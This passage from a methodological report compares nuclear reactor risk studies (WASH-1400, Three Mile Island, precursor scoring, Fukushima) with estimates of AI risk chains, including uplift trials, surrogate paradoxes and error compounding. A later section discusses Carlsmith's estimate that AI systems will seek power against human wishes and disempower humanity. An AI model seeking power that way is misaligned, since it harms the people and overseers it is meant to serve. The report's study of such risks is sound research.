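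The reviewers wrote that the "degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." An ordinary average of the same two numbers would have been about 500 times higher. The reviewers preferred to start from an actual event. During a test in Germany, operators of a US-designed reactor had found the whole shutdown system out of action. One such case in 659 reactor-years implied that the system would fail four to five times as often as the study had estimated.

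Other errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. The study took little account of operators' ability to improvise, as the staff at Browns Ferry in Alabama did in 1975 when a cable fire disabled much of the plant's emergency cooling.

The reviewers also could not be sure that the trees were complete. Nobody can list every way a complex plant can fail, so analysts can only try to show that the failures they left out contribute little risk. The study had concluded that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk, but Lewis and colleagues were unconvinced.

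An industry-side reply, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, argued that the risk was most likely 12 times lower than the study had estimated. But it agreed that the study had understated the uncertainty, with error bars too small by a factor of 13. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed on this point too. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, quotes a later NRC statement announcing that the commission no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable.

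### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water. The backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed, and the crew took eight minutes to notice. Meanwhile a relief valve had opened to release pressure and then stuck open, so water kept escaping. A light on the control panel went out, but this showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The emergency injection system came on as designed, but the operators concluded from their instruments that the reactor had too much water and turned the injection down. About half the core melted, though little radioactivity escaped.

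WASH-1400 had anticipated much of this. It found that small leaks, human error and events that force a sudden shutdown contributed a lot to the risk, whereas regulators had worried mostly about the largest pipes breaking. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation still didn't reflect this finding. The NRC's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), says the accident saved the study from irrelevance.

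The study was weaker on what the operators did. The human errors it included were mostly omissions, such as leaving a valve closed. At Three Mile Island, trained operators cut back a working safety system because they misunderstood what was happening. In the example above, the 2% for emergency injection would come from records of pumps and valves, which don't cover this kind of mistake. Three Mile Island was also a different make of plant from the two the team had analysed.

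A single accident was only moderate evidence against the estimate. US reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then, so at a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one meltdown was about 2%. At the top of the study's range, it was nearly 10%.

### Scoring the near misses

Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, the same kind of relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators had also turned down the emergency injection. The reactor was running at low power, the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the core was unharmed. Lewis and colleagues had recommended that the NRC analyse such precursors, real events that make up part of an accident sequence, and the NRC began to do so in June 1979.

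Analysts score a precursor by the probability that the rest of the sequence would have followed. Suppose the plant in the example loses its normal cooling water and the backup pumps fail as well. The core then melts if emergency injection fails (2%) or if injection works but heat removal doesn't (0.1%), so the score is 2.1%, or about 1 in 48. If instead an inspector finds that the backup pumps had been broken for a month, during which nobody needed them, the score also includes the chance of needing them that month:

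(1/20 × 1/12) × 0.021 ≈ 1 in 11,000

Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, screened about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979. They found 169 precursors and classed 52 as significant. From the precursors' scores, they estimated that severe core damage had been occurring between once every 590 and once every 220 reactor-years. This is 34 to 90 times the meltdown rate in WASH-1400, although severe core damage is a broader category.

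They also found that many of the study's failure rates were right to within a factor of ten, which they described as reasonable agreement. That may be reasonable for a single pump. But if the estimates for three links in a sequence are each three times too low, each is still within a factor of ten, while the estimated probability of the whole sequence is 27 times too low.

The estimate was controversial. Three Mile Island alone supplied about half of it, and a single accident is weak evidence for a rate. In the preface William Cottrell, who ran the Oak Ridge National Laboratory centre that produced the estimate, asked whether anyone could tell if such an accident should have been expected every 4 years or every 100. He reported that the estimate might be two or three times too low, or 10 to 100 times too high. If it was 100 times too high, the corrected figure would roughly agree with WASH-1400.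 The calculation also relied on engineers' judgement about how often crews would have repaired a failed system in time, and it mostly used generic event trees, which can miss differences between plants.

NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* records that the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had published its own review by September. The analysts revised their method in response to comments before scoring the next two years of events in a follow-up, also called *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*.

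The NRC still runs the programme, now with a separate model for each plant, and uses it mainly to rank events and spot trends. A fault now counts as a precursor if it raises the probability of core damage by at least one in a million. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* offers a public database of every precursor since the programme began. The NRC's 2024 cases include faults in several emergency diesel generators, among them one at the FitzPatrick plant in New York that leaked oil through a failed gasket.

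### One flood, many generators

Those generators matter because cooling systems need electricity. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The three running reactors shut down and the diesel generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later a tsunami flooded most of the generators, the switchgear that distributed their power, and the batteries of two of the three reactors. All three cores melted, though the third reactor's batteries lasted about a day and a half.

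Suppose three reactors have two generators each, and each generator fails 2% of the time. If the failures are independent, all six fail together about once in 16 billion times. But these generators stood low on the same coast, so the probability of losing all six was roughly the probability of a wave large enough to flood them. Geologists had already found deposits from a comparable tsunami in 869.

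Separate tests would not have revealed the problem, because each generator could pass every test in a dry building. Smaller dependencies are just as easy to miss. Suppose that in the example plant, a tenth of the backup pumps' failures come from a loss of electricity that also stops emergency injection. In separate tests, the pumps would still fail 1% of the time, and injection would fail about 2.1% of the time instead of 2%. But injection would fail 12% of the time when the backup pumps had already failed, which would raise the probability of a meltdown by about 80%.

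### The worldwide count

By March 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At the rate estimated in WASH-1400, the expected number of meltdowns over that time was 0.7. Five cores had melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. This count leaves out partial melts in small, early reactors of other designs.

| | Rate per reactor-year | Range |
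|---|---|---|
| NRC, WASH-1400 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 |
| Minarick and Kukielka, US, 1969–1979 | | 1 in 590 to 1 in 220 |
| World record, counting five cores | 1 in 2,900 | |
| World record, counting three accidents | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 23,000 to 1 in 1,700 |
| US record to 2026, one accident | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 |

The ranges in the last two rows are 95% confidence intervals that assume accidents occur independently and at a constant rate. Such an interval would be misleading for the five cores because one tsunami caused three of them to melt.

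The worldwide record suggests that WASH-1400's estimate was too low by a factor of four to seven, though it still falls just inside the confidence interval if we count accidents. The precursor estimate is too high compared with the same record. Applied to the whole world up to 2011, it implies that between 25 and 65 cores would have suffered severe damage. The estimate may have been too high from the start, or reactors may have become much safer after Three Mile Island. Minarick and Kukielka expected the changes made after that accident to lower the rate considerably.

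The comparison is also unfair because WASH-1400 covered US reactors of the 1970s. Chernobyl's reactor had a very different design and no full containment building, and its operators had disabled safety systems for a test. Few US plants are at risk from tsunamis. The US record alone fits the study well, since a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year gives a 22% chance of at least one meltdown in 5,000 reactor-years. But a rate ten times higher would fit about as well, because half a century of US operation has produced too few accidents to settle the figure.

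### How far the parallel goes

The estimates of AI-assisted cyberattacks described earlier use similar trees and share two of the weaknesses that Lewis and colleagues identified. Analysts can leave out a whole path, as they did with attacks that no human intends. They can also treat safeguards as independent when they aren't. At the company that doubled its pull requests, AI wrote much of the code and AI tools reviewed most of it. If the same model writes and reviews the code, an error it can't detect gets through both steps, much as one flood disabled several generators.

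However, Rasmussen's team had advantages that AI researchers lack. Pumps and valves change slowly, so a failure rate from 1970 was still useful in 1975, whereas a trial of an AI model can be out of date before it is published. Reactor operators also had to report their failures, so Minarick and Kukielka had 19,400 reports to search, while AI companies have published nothing on that scale.

Pumps also break by chance, whereas an attacker can choose when and where to act. In the example plant, long-term heat removal rarely fails, but a saboteur who had seen the event tree would target it because nothing backs it up. Attackers can try again after a failure, and others can copy a method that works. A success rate from last year's attacks may therefore be wrong even if the technology hasn't changed. This objection doesn't apply to the chain from AI coding to faster AI research, which needs no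 attacker, but that chain still lacks stable components and long records.

Precursor scoring would be worth copying, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is an obvious candidate. Investigators could work out which safeguards failed and which held. But to score the incident, they would need to know how often the remaining safeguards fail once the others have failed, and nobody has measured that.

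## When evidence about links supports a claim about the chain

Each of the seven cases measured one link, and the next link often behaved differently or went unmeasured.

| Link tested | Design | Result | What the next link showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools speed up experienced developers | Randomised trial, 16 people, early 2025 | Tasks took 19% longer | Finished software not measured for these developers |
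| More code leads to more finished software | Matched records of GitHub developers | Commits +109%, releases +20% | Total use of new apps flat or falling |
| Faster researchers speed up AI progress | Records of one company | Progress 1.9 times as fast, cause uncertain | Nobody has measured whether safety checks keep up |
| AI supplies novices with biological knowledge | Randomised written and computer tasks | Accuracy up from about 5% to over 17% | 5.2% finished the core laboratory tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
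| AI can carry out the steps of a cyberattack | Simulated network without defenders | Best model finished all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts | No results yet with active defenders |
| AI conversations change political attitudes | Randomised trials | About 10 points on a 100-point scale | More people signed petitions, but not most where attitudes changed most |
| Reactor parts fail at the estimated rates | Failure records and expert judgement | Many rates right to within a factor of ten | Cores melted four to seven times as often as estimated |

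The first three rows belong to the same threat chain, but multiplying them would be a mistake because they describe 16 open-source developers, a large group of GitHub users and one AI company, mostly using different tools. AI could have slowed the first group and sped up the third without the two results contradicting each other.

### When links can be multiplied

Multiplying the estimates for each link is safest when the people and the setting are the same at every link. The pass-through from commits to releases on GitHub may not apply to Anthropic's researchers, who write different code for different reasons.

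Each success rate after the first also has to be conditional on success at the earlier steps. A language model that is good at writing malware, for instance, is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Analysts often assume instead that the steps are independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current risk models rely on this assumption and that modellers can rarely justify it. Touzet and colleagues criticize published risk estimates on similar grounds. Modelling the dependence takes a lot of work, because *n* quantities form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten quantities.

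Analysts will overestimate the chain's probability if they forget a necessary step, such as buying materials without attracting attention, and underestimate the total risk if they forget a second route to the same harm.

A single cause can make several parts fail together, as the flood at Fukushima did. This is one reason why a part's failure rate when tested alone differs from its failure rate when other parts have already failed. Testing the parts together reveals such a shared cause only if it can act during the test.

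The links also have to stay the same for long enough. If one team measures the first link in 2025 and another measures the second in late 2026, the product may not describe either year. A change in one link can change another. For example, cheaper break-ins might persuade firms to buy better defences, so that fewer break-ins lead to a ransom. Jackson and colleagues say that most risk models describe a single moment, in which a likely attack meets an assumed defence. Modellers could add the defenders' responses, but they would need many more numbers, most of them uncertain.

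Estimating how much AI increases the risk requires all of the conditions above, but some claims require less. A single complete run in a simulation shows that a model *can* finish the attack there, whatever the rates for the separate steps. The intermediate claim, that AI increases the risk by some amount, requires more than two links that each have an effect in the expected direction.

### Two positive links with no effect

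Suppose half the people attempting something harmful are novices and half are experts. AI raises novices' success at a difficult step from 10% to 50% and leaves experts at 80%. Experts who succeed at the step go on to cause the harm 20% of the time. Novices who succeed never cause the harm, because they lack a skill they need later. Nobody causes the harm without succeeding at the step.

| | Novices | Experts | Average |
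|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on success at the step | +40 points | 0 | +20 points |
| Effect of success at the step on the harm | 0 | +20 points | +10 points |
| Effect of AI on the harm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A trial that gave AI to a random half of these people would correctly measure the 20-point effect. A second trial that gave a random half of them the finished result of the step would correctly measure the 10-point effect. Multiplying the two effects predicts that AI raises the rate of harm by 2 points. The true effect is zero, because AI helps only the people for whom finishing the step does not increase harm.

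If AI affects the harm only through this step, the correct formula has another term:

total effect = average effect at link 1 × average effect at link 2 + covariance of the two effects

The covariance is positive if AI gives the most help with the step to the people for whom the step matters most, and negative if it mainly helps the others. Here it is −2 points, which cancels the product of the two averages. If AI had instead raised experts' success from 40% to 80% and done nothing for novices, the averages would be the same but the true effect would be 4 points, twice the prediction. Bigger trials wouldn't fix this, because they would only estimate the same two averages more precisely. Researchers would have to report results separately for novices and experts, or follow the same people through both links.

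Conditional success rates also solve the problem, but only if researchers measure them while people are using AI. Without AI, 45% of people in the original example pass the step and 17.8% of those go on to cause the harm, which is 8% overall. With AI, 65% pass but only 12.3% of those go on to cause the harm, which is still 8%. An analyst who multiplied the new 65% by the old 17.8%, perhaps taken from police records, would get 11.6% and report an increase of 3.6 points that didn't happen.

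Multiplying the average links can also get the direction of the effect wrong. Suppose novices who fail at the step fall back on a cruder method that works 5% of the time, while those who succeed stick with the sophisticated plan, which never works for them. Success at the step then lowers novices' rate of harm by 5 points and still raises experts' by 20, for an average increase of 7.5 points. Multiplying this by AI's average effect on success at the step, 20 points, predicts that AI raises the rate of harm by 1.5 points. But AI moves 40% of novices from a method that sometimes works to one that never does, which lowers their rate of harm by 2 points and the overall rate by 1 point, even though both average links are positive.

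A strong enough second link would rule this out. If AI changes the result of the step for only 20% of people, the other 80% can contribute at most 80 points to the second link's average effect. An average above 80 points would therefore guarantee that AI increases the harm, provided that AI never makes anyone worse at the step. Few links in a threat chain will be that strong. It will usually be easier to argue that passing the step makes nobody less likely to cause harm, which would rule out AI reducing the harm but not AI having no effect on it.

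### The surrogate paradox

Medical researchers faced the same problem with surrogates, measurements that stand in for outcomes too slow to observe. Some heart drugs, for example, suppressed the irregular heartbeats that often precede sudden death. Doctors expected the drugs to save lives, but a trial found that they increased deaths.

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named the general problem the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. In this paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate improves the true outcome, yet the treatment makes the true outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even when the surrogate meets the statistical criteria earlier researchers had proposed.

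The statistician Tyler VanderWeele suggested three questions for judging the danger, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists. They apply to threat chains as well, if we count more harm as the "positive" direction:

1. Could the treatment act against the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate? AI that makes attackers faster may also help defenders to find flaws first.
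2. Could something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together? A busy project can raise both commits and releases.
3. Could the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate changes the outcome? This is what happens with the novices and experts.

The answers are a matter of judgement, but *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) also sets out formal conditions. Higher values of the surrogate must go with better outcomes, both with and without the treatment. The treatment must make high values of the surrogate more likely. Among people with the same surrogate value, those who had the treatment must do better than those who didn't. Together, these conditions guarantee that a benefit to the surrogate means a benefit to the outcome.

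The example with novices and experts meets the first two conditions and fails the third. Among people who pass the step, 12.3% cause the harm if they have AI and 17.8% if they don't. To discover this, researchers would need to know how often people with AI cause the harm, which is the information they lacked. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers conditions that researchers can check against observed data, but these don't help if nobody has observed the outcome. Such checks would be more useful in the middle of a chain, where the outcome might be a software release or a finished laboratory procedure.

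A treatment can also harm some people even when neither link harms anyone, as *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) points out. A drug might lower everyone's blood pressure, and lower blood pressure might harm nobody, but the drug could still kill a few patients by damaging their livers. The average effect could easily hide these deaths.

*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) summarises more recent work, including research on what happens when the assumptions that connect one study to another are slightly wrong. AI researchers will need similar research because they often have to apply results from one model to the next.

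### Causes that don't add up to a cause

Philosophers have found the same difficulty in single events. Christopher Hitchcock discusses a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks. The boulder causes the hiker to duck, and ducking causes the hiker to survive, but it seems wrong to conclude that the boulder causes the hiker to survive. Hitchcock takes cases like this to show that causation isn't transitive, so A can cause B and B can cause C without A causing C.

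There is only one hiker, so the problem can't be that the two links involve different people. The boulder causes both the danger and the response that removes it. Similarly, news of a powerful hacking model might lead a company to repair its servers, and the repair might stop an attack by that model. Both links hold, but the company may be no safer than if the model had never existed.

Ned Hall argues that "cause" covers two relations: *production*, in which one event helps to bring about another through a connected process, and *dependence*, in which one event makes a difference to whether another happens. He thinks production is transitive and dependence isn't. Dependence matters more in most arguments about AI risk, because the question is whether there would be less harm without the AI. Trials with a control group measure dependence one link at a time. Even if a complete log of an attack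 showed that AI helped to produce every step, the attackers might have managed just as well without it.

### Confirming a link and refuting one

If a chain has four necessary links, each with an independent 50% chance of holding, the chance that the whole chain holds is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Confirming one link doubles this to 12.5%, and confirming three raises it to 50%. Refuting any link reduces it to zero.

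Real tests are seldom that decisive. If three trials raise confidence in their links to 90% each, confidence in the whole chain rises to only 36%. Later evidence can also undermine a refutation. The result in the first row of the case table would have refuted its link for experienced developers in early 2025, but METR's later estimates, though unreliable, suggest a speedup.

Refuting a link also rules out only the routes that depend on it. If novices can't do the laboratory work even with AI, a trained biologist with AI may still be dangerous, and so may a novice with access to an automated laboratory. Each of those routes needs its own estimate.

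The most informative link to test is usually the one people doubt most. Suppose three links each have a 90% chance of holding and the fourth has a 10% chance, so the whole chain has a 7% chance. Confirming a strong link raises this to 8%, while confirming the weak one raises it to 73%. Developers can easily run written biology tests on each new model, but another high score adds little because few people still doubt that the models know a lot of biology. The laboratory link is much less certain, and the one large trial of it used models from 2025.

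Confirming several links can give a false sense of progress, because a chain with three of its four links confirmed is still as uncertain as the fourth link.

### How errors combine

Even if all the links hold, their strengths are uncertain. Suppose researchers know each of four strengths to within a factor of 2, so that the true value could be as low as half the estimate or as high as twice it. If the errors are independent, some will probably cancel out, and the product of the four estimates will be within a factor of about 4 of the true value. If the errors all go in the same direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 2⁴, or 16.

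For *n* links, each known to within a factor *f*, the general formula is:

combined factor = *f*^√(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between any two errors on a logarithmic scale. When *f* is 2, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Four links | Nine links |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 9 | about 105 |
| 1 | 16 | 512 |

If the combined estimate for a four-link chain is 1% and the errors in the links are independent, the true figure is between 0.25% and 4%. If the errors are correlated, it could be from 0.06% to 16%. A regulator might accept the first range but find the second too wide to use.

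Errors in the estimates for different links are likely to be correlated when the same experts judge every link, or when all the tests omit the same factor. For example, if none of the cybersecurity tests includes active defenders, the success rates will probably all be too high. More runs of the same tests would narrow the confidence interval around each rate but would not reduce this shared error.

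### What medicine allows

Government agencies that decide whether to pay for a new medical test face a similar choice between separate studies and a trial of the whole sequence. Ideally they would have a randomised trial comparing the health of patients given the new test with that of patients given the existing one, but such trials are rare. In 2005 Australia published guidance for combining separate studies of how accurate the test is, whether doctors change treatment because of it, and whether that treatment works. It calls this the linked evidence approach, and US and European bodies later recommended it too.

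According to Merlin, Lehman and colleagues (2013), in *The "linked evidence approach" to assess medical tests*, linked evidence is acceptable only if the patients the new test identifies are essentially the same kind as those in the treatment trials, and those trials show that the treatment works. The Australian guidance calls this the transferability assumption.

The linked approach isn't informative if the new test finds patients whom the old one would have missed and there is no evidence about patients like these. For instance, magnetic resonance imaging can find breast cancers that older methods don't detect. These extra cancers may be less dangerous or respond differently to treatment, and trials of cancer treatment have mostly involved patients with cancers that the older methods found. Merlin and colleagues conclude that a randomised trial is needed most when the new test is *more*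 accurate than the existing one.

If AI only lets professional criminals work faster, records of what professionals do after a break-in are still useful for estimating the next link in the chain. But if AI lets amateurs break in for the first time, those records describe a different group of people. A more capable model can therefore make old evidence about the later links less useful.

Merlin and colleagues reviewed Australian assessments of tests for 89 clinical uses, and 96% of them used linked evidence. The assessors reported difficulties in 22 of the 89. The most common was that they had no fully reliable way to check the new test's accuracy, so even the first link was in doubt. Another was that linked evidence usually covers patients who test positive and leaves out those who test negative, even though a negative result may spare someone an invasive procedure or send them sooner to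 the right specialist. Threat chains usually cover only the people who succeed at each step, so they could miss the novices in the second example above, who were more dangerous when they failed.

Assessors could stop before studying the treatment if a new test was no more accurate than the existing one but less safe, because the test would do more harm than good. More often, they skipped the last link because doctors already knew how well the treatment worked in those patients. The share of assessments that stopped short in this way rose from 19% in 2007 to about 50% two or three years later. In some cases, assessors may have stopped because there was no more evidence.

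The review counted the difficulties that assessors mentioned but did not check how often their conclusions were wrong, so it is better evidence that the approach is workable than that it is accurate. The rule for when not to combine studies is the part of the approach that AI researchers could most usefully copy.

### Overlapping tests and advance predictions

When an end-to-end test is impossible, tests that each cover two neighbouring steps can recover much of what separate tests miss. Take the attackers described near the start of this report, half of whom succeed at any step 90% of the time and half 10%, and give them three steps. Separate tests find 50% at each step, and multiplying gives 12.5%. A test of steps 1 and 2 in sequence finds that 41% complete both, and a test of steps 2 and 3 finds the same. Of those who pass step 2, then, 82% also pass step 3. This gives a better estimate:

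0.41 × 0.82 = 33.6%

The true figure is 36.5%. Overlapping tests remove most but not all of the error, because someone who has passed two steps is even more likely to be skilled than someone who has passed one.

In a future biology trial, participants could start the next task with the cells they had grown, instead of starting each task with materials from the organisers. Fewer people would reach the later tasks, so the trial would need more participants to measure performance on those tasks with the same precision. The organisers could give fresh materials to a random half of those who finish the first task. Comparing the two halves would show how much the quality of people's own cells affects the next task.

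Researchers can also use a chain to publish a prediction for the next link before anyone measures it. Suppose the pass-through from commits to releases stays at a quarter on the log scale. If new tools then double commits, releases should rise by 2^0.25 − 1, or 19%. A rise of 40% would mean that the pass-through had nearly doubled, and no rise would suggest that the bottleneck had got worse.

Similarly, Jackson and colleagues propose comparing the results of an uplift trial with a risk model's estimates before using those results to update the model. The order matters because if the model already includes the results, its estimates will naturally match them.

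The prediction should specify the quantity, the people and the dates. Kwa's estimate for Anthropic and METR's later measurement covered different quantities and periods, and agreeing on these beforehand would have made the comparison much more informative. The prediction also has to be narrow enough to fail. If a model allows any speedup between 1.3 and 3 times, a result of 1.9 is only weak evidence for it.

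### Does splitting a story make it look too unlikely?

When no trial is possible, people sometimes estimate every link by judgement. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) does this for the claim that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at powerful tasks such as research or hacking, make and carry out plans, and understand their own strategic situation. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

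| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that avoid seeking power against our wishes are much harder to build than ones that seek it but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
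| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, warns of the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which splitting an event into many stages makes it look less likely than it is. People may be reluctant to give any stage a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 80% will give a story at most a 26% chance if it is split into six stages, and at most 7% if the same story is split into twelve. People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier stages have already happened when they estimate a later one. If the first four premises in the table were true, the world would have ignored many warnings and suffered enormous damage, which should change our estimate of the fifth. The conclusion might also be true even if one of the stages never happens.

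Carlsmith acknowledges all of these concerns. Because catastrophe could happen in other ways, he treats 5% as a lower bound and says he might add a percentage point or two. But he replies that some events require many conditions, that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better.

He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is weak reassurance, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and tried to keep his answers consistent. A better check would be to give the six-premise version, the three-premise version and the bare conclusion to three separate groups. If the six-premise group gave much lower answers, splitting the argument into more premises would be the likely reason.

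Carlsmith's result is also very sensitive to its inputs. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises raises the result from 5% to 12%. His low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Yudkowsky's warning is a good reason to distrust low probabilities calculated from long lists of guesses, but the product rule itself gives the right answer for a route if each probability is correct and conditional on the earlier stages. Measuring the rates avoids people's reluctance to guess as high as 95%, but rates measured in isolated tests can still be too low.

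Splitting can also exaggerate a risk. If someone lists ten independent ways for a disaster to happen and gives each a 5% chance, their estimates imply about a 40% chance of disaster. Threat models with many routes and many steps can contain both errors.

### Problems the workshop left open

The experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe didn't agree on how to draw a threat chain. Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks (diagrams in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it) make different assumptions, so two teams that model the same scenario in different ways may struggle to compare their results. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain a loop, so it is awkward for modelling the chain in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Modellers would need an extension, such as a separate copy of each step for each time period.

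They also didn't settle how finely to divide a chain. More steps can capture more of the dependence between events, but each step needs data that often don't exist, and the result may look more precise than it is.

Another problem is that modellers can study only a few of the ways AI could cause harm, so their totals may be lower bounds. A lower bound can still help a government decide which defence to pay for first, but it can't show that a system is safe, because the missing scenarios might contain most of the risk. The workshop found no objective test for whether a set of scenarios is complete enough.

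Validation is harder still, because modellers have no catastrophes and few well-documented near misses to check their models against. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether a model's conclusions stay the same when its inputs change. This would expose a fragile model, but a model could pass and still be wrong. They also suggest using randomised trials to check parts of a model, an approach they call underexplored.

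The workshop's participants expected the field to need several models of the same risk. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement between models with different assumptions should increase confidence. That is reasonable if the models are wrong in different ways. If they all use the same benchmarks, or the same language model in place of human experts, they may agree because they share an error. Jackson and colleagues also warn about using AI systems to estimate the risks of AI systems. Several of them helped to develop the two risk-modelling methods they compare, so they may be somewhat optimistic about what such models can achieve.

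Finally, as criminals build AI into their ordinary work, it will get harder to find recent attacks that didn't involve it to use as a baseline. Jackson and colleagues expect that the only way to estimate uplift may then be to recruit people for trials in which some of them work without AI. METR has already found this hard to do with software developers.
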